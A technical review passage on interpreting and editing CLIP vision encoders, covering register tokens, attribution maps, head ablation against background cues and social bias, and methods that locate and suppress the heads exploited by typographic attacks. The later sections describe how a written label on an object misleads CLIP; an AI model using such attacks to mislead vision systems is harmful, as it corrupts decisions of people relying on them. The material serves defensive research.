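An extreme form of this mixing produces isolated bright spots in empty parts of a picture. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) found that many large vision transformers, including OpenCLIP, have a few patch tokens with a far greater length, or norm, than the rest. In DINOv2, the successor to DINO and the model they studied most closely, these outliers were about ten times as long as other tokens and made up about 2% of all tokens. They usually appeared on patches that closely resembled their neighbors.

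The researchers trained linear models to predict various things from a single DINOv2 token. The first two rows of the table show tests for local information, and the last two show tests for information about the whole image.

| Predicted from one token | Ordinary token | Outlier token |
|---|---|---|
| Position in the picture (accuracy, %) | 41.7 | 22.8 |
| Pixels of the patch (error, lower is better) | 18.38 | 25.23 |
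| Type of aircraft (accuracy, %) | 17.1 | 79.1 |
| Type of car (accuracy, %) | 10.8 | 85.2 |

The outliers contain less information about their own patch and much more about the whole image. Darcet and colleagues conclude that the network reuses the tokens of uninformative patches as storage.

These tokens also receive much of the class token's attention, so a head can copy information about an airplane from a token over empty sky. The bright spot comes from the high attention weight and the token's content. The token's length doesn't cause it directly, because the encoder normalizes tokens before each attention block. Subtracting the average map removes what the token contributes to all classes alike but leaves the information specific to airplanes.

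Darcet and colleagues fixed the problem by adding learned tokens, called *registers*, that the network can use for storage and discards at the end. Outliers disappeared from all three kinds of model they trained this way, including an OpenCLIP ViT-B/16. But this requires training a new encoder, so it can't repair the maps of an existing one.

In *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025) move the outliers out of the image patches without training. In OpenCLIP's ViT-B/16, the outliers appear after the MLP in layer 6, where fewer than ten neurons are consistently very active at the outlier positions. To find these "register neurons", they locate the outlier tokens in many images and select the neurons with the highest average activation there. They then add an extra token, initially all zeros, to the encoder's input. As the model runs, they copy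 each register neuron's highest activation to the extra token and set the neuron to zero everywhere else, so the outlier forms in the extra token instead of in the patches.

Zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet stays at 71.3% for ViT-B/16 and 76.4% for ViT-L/14. Setting the neurons to zero without providing the extra token lowers ViT-B/16's accuracy by about 20%, so the encoder depends on the stored information. Test-time registers also improved most segmentation scores on the same 4,276 pictures. OpenCLIP's mIoU rose from 34.7 to 40.0 and its mAP from 79.2 to 82.1, though its pixel accuracy fell from 76.0 to 74.2. These segmentation scores are for the last layer's average attention, which doesn't depend on a text. Nobody has yet reported the corresponding gain for patch contributions.

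Whatever the late heads copy from a register still reaches the image embedding, but the patch map leaves it out because a register has no position on the grid. The map may look cleaner only because part of the score has moved to the register. Reporting the register's own inner product with the text next to the map would show how large that part is.

Registers also don't undo the rest of the mixing. Shi and colleagues report that registers removed the outliers in OpenCLIP but lowered the share of pictures whose highest-scoring patch fell on the object from 39.8% to 37.6%. When Darcet and colleagues used the features of their OpenCLIP models to discover objects without labels, registers reduced the success rate on all three datasets, including from 38.8% to 37.1% on one. In the same test, registers raised DINOv2's success rate from 35.3% to 55.4%. For CLIP, removing the outliers eliminates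 the most visible errors in a map, but the remaining bright patches can still hold information from elsewhere in the image.

### Comparison with Grad-ECLIP

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Grad-ECLIP*, also start from the sum over layers and tokens, but they weight its parts by gradients. A gradient measures how much the score changes when a number inside the network changes slightly. For the last attention block, their map is

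H_i = ReLU(λ_i · Σ_c w_c · v_ic)

Here v_ic is entry c of the vector that the attention block takes from patch i, before attention weights are applied. The weight w_c is the gradient of the matching score with respect to entry c of the block's output for the class token, λ_i is an attention weight for patch i, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero.

H_i is close to a patch contribution. It would equal the inner product of the text with the last block's contribution from patch i if λ_i were the head's actual attention weight, there were no ReLU, and the normalization and the last MLP's response stayed fixed. Zhao and colleagues found the actual weights too sparse to give a useful map, so they instead rescale the underlying similarities to run from 0 to 1, which gives many more patches a substantial weight. They also treat all the heads as one. The resulting map has less noise around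 the object, but its values no longer add up to the score, and a patch can be bright even if the heads copied almost nothing from it.

To test whether the maps identify the pixels that matter, the deletion test removes pixels in order of importance, 0.5% at a time, and measures zero-shot accuracy after each of 100 steps. A good map makes accuracy fall quickly, so a low average over the steps is better. The insertion test adds pixels in the same order, so a high average is better. The table also gives two measures of localization on a different set of 12,419 images: how often the map's brightest point is on the object, and the IoU between the map and the object's mask.

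| Method | Deletion | Insertion | Insertion minus deletion | Brightest point on object | Mask IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-ECLIP | 0.246 | 0.384 | 0.137 | 0.890 | 0.287 |
| CLIPSurgery | 0.312 | 0.383 | 0.070 | 0.576 | 0.347 |
| MaskCLIP | 0.285 | 0.334 | 0.049 | 0.404 | 0.248 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.342 | 0.268 | −0.074 | 0.185 | 0.125 |
| Raw attention | 0.383 | 0.249 | −0.134 | 0.122 | 0.001 |

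CLIPSurgery, another method that changes the attention weights, has the best mask IoU but does much worse than Grad-ECLIP in the deletion test. It gives nearly the same high value to the whole object, which helps it match the object's outline but doesn't pick out the pixels that CLIP depends on most. A good segmentation score is therefore limited evidence that a map explains the model. If CLIP recognized boats partly by the water around them, an accurate explanation would highlight the water and get a lower segmentation score.

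Zhao and colleagues also asked 34 people to guess which of two captions CLIP would score higher for a picture. They were right 67.6% of the time without maps and 80.0% with them. This is weak evidence that the maps help, because each person saw only ten pictures. Everyone also did the round without maps first, so practice could explain some of the gain.

These tables don't include patch contributions, and their localization scores can't be compared with those from 2023 because the scores depend so much on the protocol. Raw attention has a mask IoU of almost zero in these tables but an mIoU of 43.83 in the 2023 results. Running the deletion and insertion tests on patch contributions would give a direct comparison. It would also show how much the mixing between patches matters in practice, because both tests change the pixels and rerun the whole encoder.

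## Removing an unwanted cue and searching by one property

A patch map may show that CLIP relied on the water behind a bird, but it gives no safe way to remove that influence, because information about the water can spread to other patches. Gandelsman and colleagues tried two methods based on attention heads instead. If a few heads supply most of the information about a property, replacing their contributions should remove that information from the image embedding. Comparing two pictures using only one of those heads should show how similar they are in that property alone.

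### The Waterbirds test

Waterbirds is a dataset of pictures that combine photographs of birds with backgrounds of water or land. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. CLIP tends to rely on the background, which can cause errors when a landbird appears over water or a waterbird over land. These mismatched pictures make up half of the 5,794 in the test set.

Two kinds of bird and two backgrounds make four groups. The usual measure is *worst-group accuracy*, the lowest accuracy among the four. The intact ViT-L/14 classifies 73.1% of all the pictures correctly but only 47.7% of the landbirds over water, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

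Gandelsman and colleagues removed the background cue in three steps:

1. Read the TextSpan labels and mark by hand every head whose role is geography or the kind of scene.
2. Replace the direct contributions of the marked heads with their averages.
3. Add up the terms again and classify each picture as before.

In an invented example, a picture shows a landbird over water. The object heads contribute 0.03 to the difference between the "landbird" and "waterbird" scores, and the scene heads contribute −0.05. The total is −0.02, so the classifier chooses "waterbird". If the scene heads' contribution averages zero over the dataset, mean-ablating them leaves 0.03, and the classifier chooses "landbird". The ablation also removes evidence for the correct class when a waterbird appears over water, so accuracy on the matched groups can fall.

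As a control, the researchers ablated ten random heads, repeated this five times and kept the best result. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent and the gains in percentage points.

| Encoder | Intact | Best random ablation | Location heads ablated | Total gain | Gain over control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 45.6 | 52.3 | 57.5 | 11.9 | 5.2 |
| ViT-L/14 | 47.7 | 57.7 | 72.9 | 25.2 | 15.2 |
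| ViT-H/14 | 37.2 | 37.0 | 43.3 | 6.1 | 6.3 |

The random ablations produce about 40% of the gain in ViT-L/14 and more than half of it in ViT-B/16. Some random draws probably include location heads. Worst-group accuracy can also rise without any change in how much the classifier relies on the background. For example, an ablation that pushes every picture toward "landbird" raises accuracy on landbirds over water.

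Using the best of five draws makes the control stricter than using their average. But Gandelsman and colleagues don't report how many heads they marked or which layers the random heads came from. If they marked more than ten, or drew random heads from early layers with almost no direct effect, the comparison would favor the labelled heads.

### Why the gain is smaller in two encoders

The accuracy for each group, before and after ablating the location heads, helps explain the differences between encoders:

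| Group | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 | ViT-H/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird over water | 86.1 → 80.5 | 93.1 → 92.1 | 69.8 → 62.3 |
| Waterbird over land | 63.5 → 81.6 | 66.2 → 77.8 | 37.2 → 43.3 |
| Landbird over water | 45.6 → 57.5 | 47.7 → 72.9 | 71.0 → 87.9 |
| Landbird over land | 96.1 → 94.3 | 94.8 → 94.9 | 96.4 → 98.0 |

In ViT-L/14, both mismatched groups improve by more than 11 points, and the matched groups hardly change. A general shift toward one class couldn't produce this pattern, so the ablation reduced the influence of the background.

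ViT-H/14 misclassifies many waterbirds even over water, so it favors "landbird" whatever the background. The ablation narrows the accuracy gap between waterbirds over water and over land from 32.6 points to 19.0, but their average accuracy on the two backgrounds stays at about 53%. Removing the background cue can't correct the preference for "landbird", so the small gain in worst-group accuracy understates how much of the cue the ablation removed.

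In ViT-B/16, the background no longer makes much difference to accuracy on waterbirds, but accuracy on landbirds is still 36.8 points lower over water than over land. Some of the background information probably reaches the embedding through heads that the researchers didn't mark. Far fewer heads had a clear role in ViT-B/16 than in ViT-L/14 in the hand-scored comparison of encoders. A head that mixes scenes with other properties is hard to classify as a location head. Ablating it may also remove useful information about the bird, which could explain part of the 5.6-point loss on waterbirds over water.

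### Repeating the test and finding heads without labels

*Debiasing CLIP* (Yeo, Mao and colleagues, 2025) repeated the label-based ablation on OpenCLIP models of the same three sizes. Worst-group accuracy rose from 49.7% to 62.3% in ViT-B/16, from 44.5% to 61.8% in ViT-L/14 and from 50.3% to 58.7% in ViT-H/14. ViT-L/14 again gained the most and ViT-H/14 the least, but ViT-L/14 gained 17.3 points instead of 25.2. The intact ViT-H/14 also scored 13 points higher than in the original test. The results could differ because the two teams worded the class texts differently or marked different heads.

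CounterAnimal is a set of animal photographs from 45 ImageNet classes, with a harder subset whose backgrounds make CLIP less accurate. On that subset, the label-based ablation lowered accuracy by 2.2 points in ViT-B/16, 3.6 in ViT-L/14 and 1.3 in ViT-H/14, so the good results on Waterbirds don't justify removing location heads from classifiers in general. With 45 classes to distinguish, information about habitat may help more often than it misleads.

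The user also has to know the misleading cue in advance. On Waterbirds, the cue is known because the dataset's creators put it there. On a new task, the labels show which heads carry location but not whether location is misleading the classifier.

Yeo and colleagues avoid the hand labelling with a method called Locate-Then-Correct. For each mismatched picture, they find the head that contributes most to the choice between the two classes. Heads that rank first more often in misclassified pictures than in correctly classified ones probably encode the background, so the researchers mean-ablate them. Heads with the opposite pattern probably encode the bird, and the researchers strengthen them along text directions for differences between the two kinds of bird, as described by GPT-4o.

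Worst-group accuracy rises to 73.3% in ViT-B/16, 74.6% in ViT-L/14 and 71.3% in ViT-H/14. The method also strengthens useful heads, which helps more than the ablation does, so these figures don't fairly compare two ways of choosing heads. The method still requires a known cue, because someone has to mark which pictures have a mismatched background. In a variant, CLIP predicts the background, but the user must still specify that the background is the cue.

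Yeo and colleagues also found that CLIP relies most on a different set of heads when it classifies the background itself. Ablating those heads reduces background classification accuracy much more than ablating the heads their method selects. They interpret the selected heads as linking a background to a kind of bird. TextSpan's labels don't separate these two kinds of head, so ablating every location head may also make the embedding worse for recognizing places.

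### Searching for pictures with one property in common

An ordinary image search compares whole embeddings, so a photograph of a red car may return other cars, other red things or other streets. Gandelsman and colleagues instead compare the contributions of a single head. For a query picture I and another picture I′, the score is

s(I, I′) = c_head(I) · c_head(I′)

and the search returns the pictures with the highest scores. The user chooses the property by choosing the head and doesn't have to describe its value in words. In one of their examples, a color head returns pictures of black-and-white objects, and for the same query a counting head returns pictures with two objects.

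The paper supports this search only with examples and gives no measure of accuracy. The ablation results are indirect evidence for some heads. They show that location heads carry information about location, but not that images with similar contributions from those heads come from similar places. A head's contribution can also vary with other properties, all of which affect the inner product.

A test would need images with independent annotations for properties such as color and object type. Researchers could then count how many of the top results share the query's color and compare that count with those for the whole embedding and for other heads. A good color head should return images that match the query's color even when the objects differ.

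The raw inner product can also rank pictures wrongly when a head's contributions share a large constant. In the invented head from the discussion of the modality gap, the first number of each contribution stands for "red" and the second for "round", and the constant is (0, 10). If the query is (3, 11), a picture with the contribution (3, 9) matches it in redness and scores 108, but one with (−3, 11), at the opposite end of the red axis, scores 112 and ranks higher. Subtracting the average (0, 10) from all three vectors changes the scores to 8 and −8, so the red picture comes first. Dividing by the vectors' lengths as well would keep pictures with unusually large contributions from ranking high for many queries, but the published formula includes neither step.

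### Pruning heads to reduce social bias

Madasu and colleagues tested whether the heads with the most consistent labels also contribute to social bias. They pruned the heads with the top Concept Consistency Score and searched sets of pictures of people with neutral prompts, such as "A photo of doctor", for 104 occupations. They measured bias with *MaxSkew*:

MaxSkew = max over groups of ln(share of the top K results / equal share)

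It is zero when every group has an equal share. The published values appear to be multiplied by 100. On that scale, a score of 65 means the most over-represented group appears about 1.9 times as often as it would with equal shares.

The table gives MaxSkew on FairFace, a dataset of face photographs, and the accuracy on Food-101, a food classification task, before and after pruning.

| Encoder | Race skew | Gender skew | Food-101 accuracy (%) |
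|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32, OpenAI | 61.75 → 60.47 | 41.24 → 41.11 | 84.01 → 73.42 |
| ViT-B/32, DataComp | 49.20 → 48.32 | 21.35 → 20.97 | 41.66 → 38.13 |
| ViT-B/16, OpenAI | 64.61 → 55.55 | 40.19 → 38.21 | 88.73 → 76.35 |
| ViT-B/16, LAION | 59.21 → 56.72 | 43.55 → 43.11 | 86.63 → 67.54 |
| ViT-L/14, OpenAI | 59.28 → 59.75 | 34.70 → 32.23 | 93.07 → 90.75 |
| ViT-L/14, LAION | 61.92 → 55.59 | 43.02 → 39.17 | 91.02 → 86.45 |

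Eleven of the twelve skew scores fall, but most of the changes are small and the loss of accuracy is often large. Race skew in OpenAI's ViT-B/16 falls the most, by 9.06 points, but the model's ImageNet-A accuracy also falls, from 49.85% to 25.49%.

On SocialCounterfactuals, another set of pictures of people, pruning OpenAI's ViT-B/32 lowers race skew from 3.65 to 2.43 and gender skew from 4.05 to 1.22. In OpenAI's ViT-L/14, race skew falls from 2.43 to 0.81 and gender skew from 2.42 to 1.62. But gender skew in ViT-B/16 rises from 0.81 to 2.03.

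These changes may involve only a few occupations. All the scores are close to multiples of 0.405, which is the natural logarithm of 1.5. For gender, K is 4, and an occupation has this skew when three of the people in its top four pictures are of the same gender. If the scores are averages over about 100 occupations, the number of occupations with this imbalance fell from ten to three in ViT-B/32 and rose from two to five in ViT-B/16.

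Madasu and colleagues conclude that heads with consistent labels are the main contributors to social bias. Their results don't establish this, because the bias tests don't include a control that prunes random heads. Pruning any important heads might make the encoder worse at matching people to occupations, which could make its results more even across groups. Pruning random heads until accuracy fell by the same amount would test this explanation.

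Choosing heads by a relevant label is more targeted. Yeo and colleagues used generated pictures of men and women in the same occupations and measured the gap in classification accuracy between genders. Ablating heads they had labelled by hand lowered the average gap from 16.3 to 11.0 points in ViT-B/16, from 12.9 to 10.2 in ViT-L/14 and from 15.2 to 12.7 in ViT-H/14.

They then applied the same ablations to FairFace, with prompts for words such as "evil" and "smart". Gender skew fell from 31.3 to 16.8 in ViT-B/16 and from 30.1 to 26.2 in ViT-L/14, but rose slightly in ViT-H/14, from 13.3 to 13.9. Ablating the heads that Locate-Then-Correct selected gave identical scores in the two smaller encoders, so the two methods probably chose the same or nearly the same heads. This gives the hand labels some independent support.

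### Choosing heads by performance

The Attention Ablation Technique (AAT), introduced in *Not All Attention Heads Are What You Need*, searches the whole image encoder for heads whose suppression improves retrieval, without using labels. Retrieval means finding the right picture for a caption, or the reverse.

AAT weakens a head without removing it. It multiplies the attention weights on image patches by β = 0.1, then rescales all the weights to sum to 1. If a head gives the class token a weight of 0.2 and the patches a total of 0.8, the patches' share falls to 0.08/0.28, or about 29%. Like soft pruning, AAT changes the head while the encoder runs, so it also alters the head's indirect effects through later layers.

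Because the number of possible combinations is enormous, AAT has two ways to search, each using about 1,000 pairs of images and texts:

- *Genetic search* represents each combination as a list of ones and zeros, with a one for every suppressed head. It repeatedly mixes and mutates the best lists. A list scores well if captions are much closer to their own pictures than to the most similar wrong ones.
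- *Gradient search* gives each head its own β between 0 and 1 and adjusts these values with CLIP's training objective. The encoder's own weights stay fixed.

The researchers tested Chinese-CLIP on COCO-CN, a set of photographs with Chinese captions, and used the validation set for the search. The table gives mean recall on the separate test set. Mean recall is the average of three percentages: the share of queries with a correct result in the top 1, top 5 and top 10.

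| Encoder | Task | Intact | Genetic search | Gradient search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | Text to image | 81.1 | 83.8 | 84.3 |
| ViT-B | Image to text | 77.8 | 82.3 | 83.0 |
| ViT-L | Text to image | 82.4 | 84.7 | 85.3 |
| ViT-L | Image to text | 79.3 | 83.4 | 84.9 |
| ViT-H | Text to image | 85.1 | 87.0 | 88.0 |
| ViT-H | Image to text | 80.9 | 83.4 | 87.6 |

The paper's headline result is for ViT-H on image-to-text retrieval, where mean recall rises 11.1 points, from 42.9% to 54.0%. That test uses all of COCO-CN, including the 1,000 validation pictures used in the search. On the separate test set, the largest gain is 6.7 points. English CLIP models improve less, by at most 2.6 points on the test set of MS COCO, a standard collection of captioned photographs.

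The heads selected on COCO-CN also raise ViT-B's text-to-image recall on Flickr30k-CNA, another Chinese dataset, from 80.42% to 82.94% with genetic search and 83.41% with gradient search. Selecting heads on Flickr30k-CNA itself adds less than half a percentage point to either result.

The effect of AAT depends on the kind of picture. On ReCoS, a varied retrieval benchmark, AAT raises the average share of correct first results for an English ViT-B from 74.8% to about 77.5% on natural images. On pictures of code, calculations and Chinese text, the average falls from 17.1% to 14.6% with genetic search. The heads that AAT suppresses, which make up between 31% and 40% of the heads in the English models, therefore have some use.

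AAT improves retrieval without identifying which property caused the errors. TextSpan could label the heads that AAT suppresses in the last few layers and show whether they share a role. It would explain less about the early heads that AAT suppresses, because their effects are mostly indirect.

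## Finding and suppressing the heads that read written words

Writing in a picture can mislead CLIP, as the background did in Waterbirds. If someone sticks a note with the word "pot" on a melon, CLIP may classify the melon as a pot. Goh and colleagues described this fault in 2021, and a picture that exploits it is now called a *typographic attack*. CLIP probably learned to read because the writing in a picture often repeats words from its caption. *Not What You Asked For* (2026), a study of household robots, cites a benchmark in which typographic attacks lowered the accuracy of 99 vision-language models by an average of 26%.

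TextSpan associated head L22H8 in ViT-L/14 with letters, which suggests that a few heads might carry most of the information about written words. Two research groups have since looked for such heads without TextSpan, suppressed them, and measured whether CLIP went back to naming the object.

### Dyslexify's search by attention

Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Dyslexify*, first looked for the layers where writing reaches the class token. They made a copy of ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, with a wrong class name written on each picture. They trained linear classifiers on the class token after every layer. Accuracy at predicting the object rose gradually through the network, while accuracy at predicting the written word stayed low in the first half, rose sharply in the second, and passed 99% by the last layer. Attention blocks raised both accuracies and MLPs tended to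 lower them, so they searched only the attention heads.

They ranked the heads with a *Typographic Attention Score*, which measures how much of the class token's attention to patches goes to patches with writing:

T(l, h) = Σ_x [Σ_{i in text} α(i, l, h) / Σ_{i ≥ 1} α(i, l, h)]

The outer sum runs over 10,000 photographs x, with text added in the lowest two rows of patches. In ViT-B/16, only heads in the second half of the network had unusually high scores, and L6H5 had the highest.

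L6H5 also gives patches more total attention when a picture contains writing, and tends to leave more on the class token when it doesn't. Some ordinary ImageNet pictures also drew a lot of patch attention, and many of these had watermarks or copyright tags. The class token therefore seems to be the default target of this head's attention when a picture has no text.

High attention to text doesn't prove that a head causes the fault, so Hufe and colleagues choose the heads by testing them:

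1. Take the head with the highest remaining score and set its contribution to the class token to zero, along with those of the heads already chosen.
2. Skip the head if accuracy on the attacked pictures doesn't rise.
3. Otherwise keep it, unless accuracy on clean pictures has fallen by 1 percentage point or more from the original. In that case, stop.
4. Also stop after a run of ten or so skipped heads.

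The search selected 8 heads in ViT-B/16 and between 24 and 29 in each of four larger encoders. It needs labeled images because it measures accuracy at every step. The paper lists 288 heads for ViT-L, although ViT-L/14 has 384. This may only be an error in the table, but anyone reusing the code should check that the search covers every head.

### Sparse dictionaries for single heads

A head can attend to a word without copying anything about it. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, from the University of Virginia, therefore examines both where each head attends and what it copies.

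The method uses a *sparse dictionary*, a long list of learned features from which a network rebuilds a vector using only a few at a time. A single number in a head's output may mix several concepts, but a feature that is active on few pictures is more likely to stand for one. The dictionary for an attention block with H heads is

z = TopK(W_1 x_1, …, W_H x_H)

ō = D z

with learned offsets omitted. Here x_h is the output of head h before the block's output matrix, which has 64 numbers in ViT-L/14. The matrix W_h turns it into 1,024 feature values. TopK keeps the 128 largest values in the block and sets the rest to zero, and D turns the result into a prediction ō of the block's output o. Training on unlabeled ImageNet pictures minimizes ‖o − ō‖². The heads share D, but each has its own W_h, so every feature belongs to one head. The researchers trained these dictionaries for the last 20% of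 the layers.

They then score each feature in two ways and average the scores over the head. The *Clarity Score* is the average cosine similarity between the N pictures that activate feature c most strongly:

CS(c) = [1 / (N(N − 1))] Σ_{i ≠ j} cos(e_i, e_j)

where e_i is CLIP's image embedding of picture i. If a feature responds to Siamese cats, its pictures look alike and the score is high. If it responds to writing, its pictures may show a book, a camera and a shop front, and the score is low. A head counts as a reading head if its average is more than one standard deviation below the mean for its layer.

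A low Clarity Score is only indirect evidence of reading, because a feature that responds to a color or to several unrelated things could also score low. The researchers therefore suppressed late heads one at a time and measured how much each suppression helped on attacked pictures. The rank correlation between this improvement and the Clarity Score was 0.71 in ViT-B/16 but only 0.40 in ViT-H/14.

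CLIP's sensitivity to written words, which the score is meant to detect, can also distort the score. When the researchers wrote words from a set of only five on the scoring pictures, the correlation fell to 0.17 in ViT-B/16 and to zero in ViT-H/14. CLIP gives pictures with the same word similar embeddings, so the reading features looked as coherent as object features. Measuring similarity with DINOv2, which was not trained on text, avoided the problem.

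### The Text Attribution Score

The *Text Attribution Score* measures whether a feature depends on patches with writing. The researchers add a word in the margin of each picture, so they know which patches contain it. Let a_j be the class token's attention to token j, and g_j the match between the feature and what the head would copy from that token. The feature receives b = Σ_j a_j g_j. Raising the raw attention score s_j slightly, before the weights are made to sum to 1, changes b at the rate

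∂b/∂s_j = a_j (g_j − b)

This is positive when token j matches the feature better than the weighted average. TAS_text is the mean of the positive values over text patches, with negative values counted as zero, and TAS_other is the same for the other patches. The normalized score is

nTAS = TAS_text / (TAS_text + TAS_other)

In an invented picture with one text patch and one dog patch, b = 0.3 × 2 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.8:

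| Token | Attention a_j | Match g_j | a_j (g_j − b) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class token | 0.5 | 0 | −0.40 |
| Text patch | 0.3 | 2 | 0.36 |
| Dog patch | 0.2 | 1 | 0.04 |

The nTAS is 0.36/0.40, or 0.9. If the text patch had a match of 0 instead of 2, b would be 0.2, only the dog patch would have a positive value, and the nTAS would be 0. The share of patch attention on text, which Dyslexify uses, is 0.6 in both cases.

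The score depends more on how writing looks than on what it means. Replacing the words with scrambled letter shapes gave almost the same ranking of heads in ViT-B/16 (rank correlation 0.98) and a similar one in ViT-H/14 (0.79). In ViT-B/16, even a ranking made with a blank margin predicted the effect of suppression about as well as one made with real words, so some of the heads the score identifies may respond to borders in general.

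The dictionary isn't needed for this kind of score. Ranking heads directly by their gradients predicted the effect of suppression better than nTAS did, with a correlation of 0.65 against 0.57 in ViT-B/16 and 0.40 against 0.35 in ViT-H/14. The Clarity Score, however, works better with separate encoders for the heads. With one dictionary for all heads in a block, its correlation fell from 0.71 to 0.49 in ViT-B/16 and from 0.40 to 0.12 in ViT-H/14.

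### Random directions in place of a dictionary

The same group had already found heads that read written words without using a dictionary, in *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026). They replaced the learned features with random directions (1,024 for a head with 64 dimensions), computed the nTAS for each direction, and averaged the results over the head. The search used 1,280 pictures and took 7.5 to 45.7 seconds per encoder on one GPU.

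Their explanation is that some random directions will lie close to a real concept, and that this is more likely in a head's small space than in the whole residual stream. But they average over all the directions, not just the lucky ones. For a random direction, the expected positive part of a patch's attribution is proportional to

a_j ‖v_j − o‖

where v_j is the vector the head would copy from patch j and o is the head's actual output for the class token. The average score therefore depends mostly on how much attention the writing gets and how far its vector differs from the head's output. That would explain why the heads' scores hardly change between random draws, and it suggests that the method could skip the sampling and compute this quantity directly.

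The number of heads chosen matters only when it is very small. In ViT-H/14, thresholds of 0.5, 1 and 2 standard deviations above the layer's mean selected 24, 15 and 4 heads, respectively. Accuracy on RTA-100, a set of 1,000 typographic attacks, was 75.9% with 24 heads selected, 76.3% with 15 and 66.5% with 4.

### Moving attention back to the class token

Both Virginia papers suppress a head by changing its attention weights, an intervention that Hufe and colleagues had used to show that the heads in their circuit cause the fault. The class token's attention to itself becomes α, and the patches share what is left in their original proportions:

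a′_0 = α

a′_j = a_j (1 − α) / Σ_{i ≥ 1} a_i, for each patch j

Suppose a head gives attention weights of 0.2 to the class token, 0.6 to a text patch and 0.2 to a dog patch. With α = 0.8, the weights become 0.8, 0.15 and 0.05. With α = 1, the class token gets all the weight and the head copies nothing from the picture. Hufe and colleagues found that attacks became less effective as α rose. The Virginia group uses α = 1.

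With α = 1, the head still copies the class token's own content, including any words that an earlier head put there. Setting the head's output to zero, as Dyslexify does in its final models, removes this content too. Like soft pruning, both interventions change what later layers compute, so they can be effective on heads such as L6H5, whose direct effect on the embedding should be small.

An adaptive version leaves a head alone unless its output is unusually large. For each chosen head, the researchers measure the length φ of its contribution to the class token's running sum, and record the mean μ and standard deviation σ of φ over pictures without text. At test time they suppress the head only if

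(φ − μ) / σ > θ

They choose θ for each encoder based on the encoder's accuracy on half of a set of attacked pictures, so this version needs some labeled examples even when they select the heads with the Clarity Score.

### Results on five encoders

The table gives the averages that *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* reports for five OpenCLIP encoders, from ViT-B/16 to ViT-bigG/14. They measure zero-shot accuracy at naming the object, in percent. Disentangling and PAINT are small sets of photos of everyday objects with notes stuck on them. For edited ImageNet, the researchers used an image-editing model to add words to ImageNet pictures in forms such as neon signs, billboards and watermarks. Defense-Prefix is an earlier method that trains an extra token to put before each class name.

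| Method | RTA-100 | Disentangling | PAINT | Edited ImageNet | Clean pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 55.1 | 45.6 | 55.1 | 57.7 | 81.5 |
| Defense-Prefix | 63.6 | 67.8 | 67.8 | 70.1 | 81.4 |
| Dyslexify | 66.1 | 63.7 | 70.9 | 71.4 | 81.3 |
| Clarity Score | 69.9 | 82.4 | 70.9 | 75.3 | 80.5 |
| Clarity Score, adaptive | 67.7 | 76.8 | 68.4 | 74.8 | 81.4 |
| nTAS | 70.8 | 75.8 | 71.6 | 76.7 | 81.1 |
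| nTAS, adaptive | 69.4 | 73.0 | 70.5 | 76.2 | 81.2 |

Selecting heads by Clarity Score raises accuracy on RTA-100 by 14.8 points and on Disentangling by 36.8. It lowers accuracy on clean pictures by 1.0 point, mostly because ViT-bigG/14 loses 3.3 points. The adaptive version reduces that encoder's loss to 0.4 points, but its average gains are 2.2 points smaller on RTA-100 and 5.6 points smaller on Disentangling.

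A comparison with random heads supports the Clarity Score's selection. For each encoder, the researchers drew 20 random sets of heads from the same late layers, each the same size as the selected set, and suppressed them in the same way. Across encoders, the average change in accuracy on attacked ImageNet pictures ranged from a loss of 5.1 points to a gain of 7.9, and clean accuracy fell by 3.9 to 11.6 points. Suppressing the selected heads worked better than suppressing the best random set in every encoder, though by only 0.2 points in ViT-bigG/14. This control is stronger than those in the Waterbirds and Concept Consistency Score experiments because it matches both the number of heads and their part of the network.

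The ranking of the methods is less certain, because the group that developed the new ones also ran the comparison. Dyslexify scores 63.7% and 67.6% on Disentangling in the group's two papers, while its original results average 70.7%. The rows may also have been scored on different sets of pictures. The intact ViT-bigG/14 scores 42.5% on Disentangling, which is 68 out of 160 but not a whole number out of 180. Defense-Prefix scores 67.2% with ViT-H/14, which fits 121 out of 180 but no whole number out of 160. This difference probably doesn't explain the new method's lead, because the smaller set seems to be harder. The intact encoders average 45.6% in this paper and 51.3% in the group's other paper, where the scores fit 180 pictures.

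RTA-100 provides more reliable evidence because it is much larger than the other two sets of notes. The Clarity Score leads Dyslexify on it by 3.8 points in the group's own run and by 1.4 points using Dyslexify's original results. The lead comes from the three largest encoders. Dyslexify does better in ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/14.

Using random directions, Liu and colleagues report 71.7% on RTA-100 and 78.7% on Disentangling, with clean accuracy at 81.0%. This simpler method therefore roughly matches the trained dictionaries.

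The Virginia group, a competing team, also partially replicated Dyslexify, finding that it raised RTA-100 accuracy by 11 points. *QuISE* (Lu, Yin and Huang, 2026), by an unrelated team, also uses Dyslexify as a baseline, on three other attack benchmarks. It doesn't test the dictionary method, which still hasn't been independently replicated.

### How well heads separate reading from seeing

If a few heads did all the reading, suppressing them would work as well as removing the writing from the picture. To compare the two, Hufe and colleagues used text-detection software to find the writing in each attacked ImageNet-100 picture and blurred it before running the intact encoder. The table gives accuracy in percent.

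| Encoder | Intact | Dyslexify | Writing blurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 46.94 | 66.84 | 68.52 |
| ViT-L | 51.90 | 72.22 | 75.12 |
| ViT-H | 54.08 | 75.34 | 79.98 |
| ViT-G | 46.70 | 68.76 | 79.56 |
| ViT-bigG | 61.90 | 78.64 | 80.84 |

In ViT-B, suppressing eight heads comes within 1.7 points of blurring the text. In ViT-G the gap is 10.8 points, so a good deal of the writing still influences the embedding. Blurring is the better defense in every encoder, and it changes clean accuracy by at most 0.3 points. Its main drawback is that it has to be applied to every picture, whereas Dyslexify changes the encoder once.

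The two searches also found different heads. Dyslexify's top-ranked head in ViT-B/16, L6H5, lies outside the late layers that the Virginia group searched, yet both methods bring this encoder to between 66% and 69% on RTA-100. The scores may be similar because later reading heads depend partly on what earlier ones have copied to the class token. Suppressing both sets together would show whether they belong to the same pathway.

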